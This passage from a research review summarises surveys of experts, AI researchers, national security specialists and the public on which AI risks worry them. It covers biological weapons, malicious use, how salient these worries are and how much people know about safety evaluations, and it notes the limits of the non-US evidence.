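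Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. That is more than twice the 12.5% expected if the experts had picked at random, but nearly three-quarters left it out of their top three. The list may have split the vote, since 21.6% chose a separate item, "dangerous capabilities", and the researchers acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon could belong under both.

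A larger survey of AI researchers found more everyday concerns. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in summer 2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public. The public's top four choices from a list of possible harms were disinformation, use of personal data without consent, cybercrime, and worse customer service. The researchers chose the same top three.

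When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their one greatest worry in their own words, malicious use was the most common category of answer, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk. "Malicious use" covers everything from petty fraud to weapons. The paper quotes one researcher who worried about how "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would use AI. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and they may differ from those who did not.

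National security specialists are more alarmed about extreme outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, reports in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that 40% of those it surveyed saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2050. People who study attacks for a living may be more alarmed because they know more about them or because they find them easier to imagine, and a survey can't show which explanation is right.

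The Seismic Foundation, which works on public communication about AI, asked 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland where AI would help or harm. They expected it to do the most good in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention". Many of them probably thought of vaccines and early detection of outbreaks, since "prevention" brings medicine to mind before terrorism. They may have been right that AI will help with medicine, but the answer suggests that few people associate "biosecurity" with a chatbot helping someone to make a virus.

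The available surveys therefore do not allow a direct comparison of how experts and the public rank biological risk. A fair comparison would require asking both groups in the same month to rank the same list of risks, with biological weapons as a separate item.

### Worries that people raise unprompted

Polls mostly measure concern about dangers that the interviewer names. Measuring salience requires an open question, like the one McCombs and Shaw used in 1968.

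In Daily Sabah's article, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on people. If a pollster had asked him about human survival, he might well have said he was concerned, and the result would not have shown that he worried more about losing his job.

*Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the polling firm Civiqs, draws on more than 10,000 respondents and found that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were inaccurate information, malicious use by "bad actors", and too little control and regulation. So people think of misuse in general without seeing it on a list. But they had already been asked about AI and safety, so the answers don't show how AI compares with other problems in their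 minds.

Biological weapons and cyberattacks seem to come up less often. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes how researchers searched the internet for common worries about AI before surveying 403 Americans in October 2025. Their list of 16 worries included scams, armed drones, fake romantic partners and low-quality AI content, but neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control. They couldn't rate biological weapons, so the survey didn't measure how much they feared them. Still, the omission is modest evidence that the researchers did not often come across worries about biological weapons in their search.

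Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled people in Britain and found that they were considerably less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change.

People worry about AI when asked but seldom have it in mind, which may explain why warnings have produced so little public activity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and see no connection between the warning and their own lives. Warnings about biological misuse might face fewer of these obstacles, because an epidemic may be easier to picture than a superintelligent machine, particularly since COVID. Trippenbach and two co-authors work in public campaigning or communication, and the paper predates the events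 of 2026.

### What people know about safety evaluations

None of these polls tested whether people know that developers run safety evaluations, what the results mean or who disputes them. Reuters/Ipsos came closest to measuring awareness by asking whether people had followed the slowdown news. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as following it, which could be anything from glancing at a headline to reading several articles.

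Some poll questions mention evaluation but don't measure what people know about it. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". Companies already evaluate their models, though experts disagree about whether the tests are good enough. People might have chosen this answer because they distrust the existing tests or because they think there are none. Similarly, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. This shows strong support for outside checks, but not that people have heard of the UK AI Security Institute or any particular critic.

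In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% considered the warnings marketing. Of all the polls, this one came closest to testing whether people had adopted an objection from the public debate. But people can suspect a company of advertising without having read any criticism, and the two answers are compatible, since an executive can believe a warning and also profit from it.

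In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) examined knowledge more directly. They gave 960 Americans realistic scenarios in which a fictional chatbot called Waso failed, for instance by inventing a fact. Participants widely recognised problems they could see in the chatbot's answers, but were often unaware of problems that began earlier, in the developer's decisions about design and release, such as how it had collected its data.

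Safety evaluations also happen before release and out of users' sight, so the public probably knows little about them. This is an inference, because the study did not cover these evaluations and its participants came from an online panel.

A pollster could measure this knowledge with a few factual questions, such as why Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The pollster could also describe novices who succeeded at a task while using a chatbot, and ask what else respondents would need to know before concluding that the chatbot had helped. The share who asked for a comparison group would tell us more about public understanding than the answers to another question about fear.

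### The evidence outside the United States

All the polls from September and October 2026 discussed here sampled Americans. The British evidence is older, so it can't show how the British public reacted to the events of 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues used a survey from 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi tested their British participants in May 2024. For *New Polling for the Center for Long Term Resilience (CLTR)*, Public First asked 2,011 people about extreme risks, AI and biotechnology in late 2024, half a year before the first precautionary warnings about new models.

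American results may not apply elsewhere. Many of the questions are about competition with China, American companies or Trump, and Gallup asked about attacks on the United States. People in a country that imports its AI may worry more about depending on foreign companies, and may differ from Americans in how much they trust their own government.

Coverage and opinion are especially hard to compare outside rich countries. Allaham and colleagues collected 1,255 articles from India, but all were in English and nearly half came from the Times of India, so the sample leaves out news in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The Seismic Foundation surveyed five countries, none of them in Asia, Africa or Latin America.
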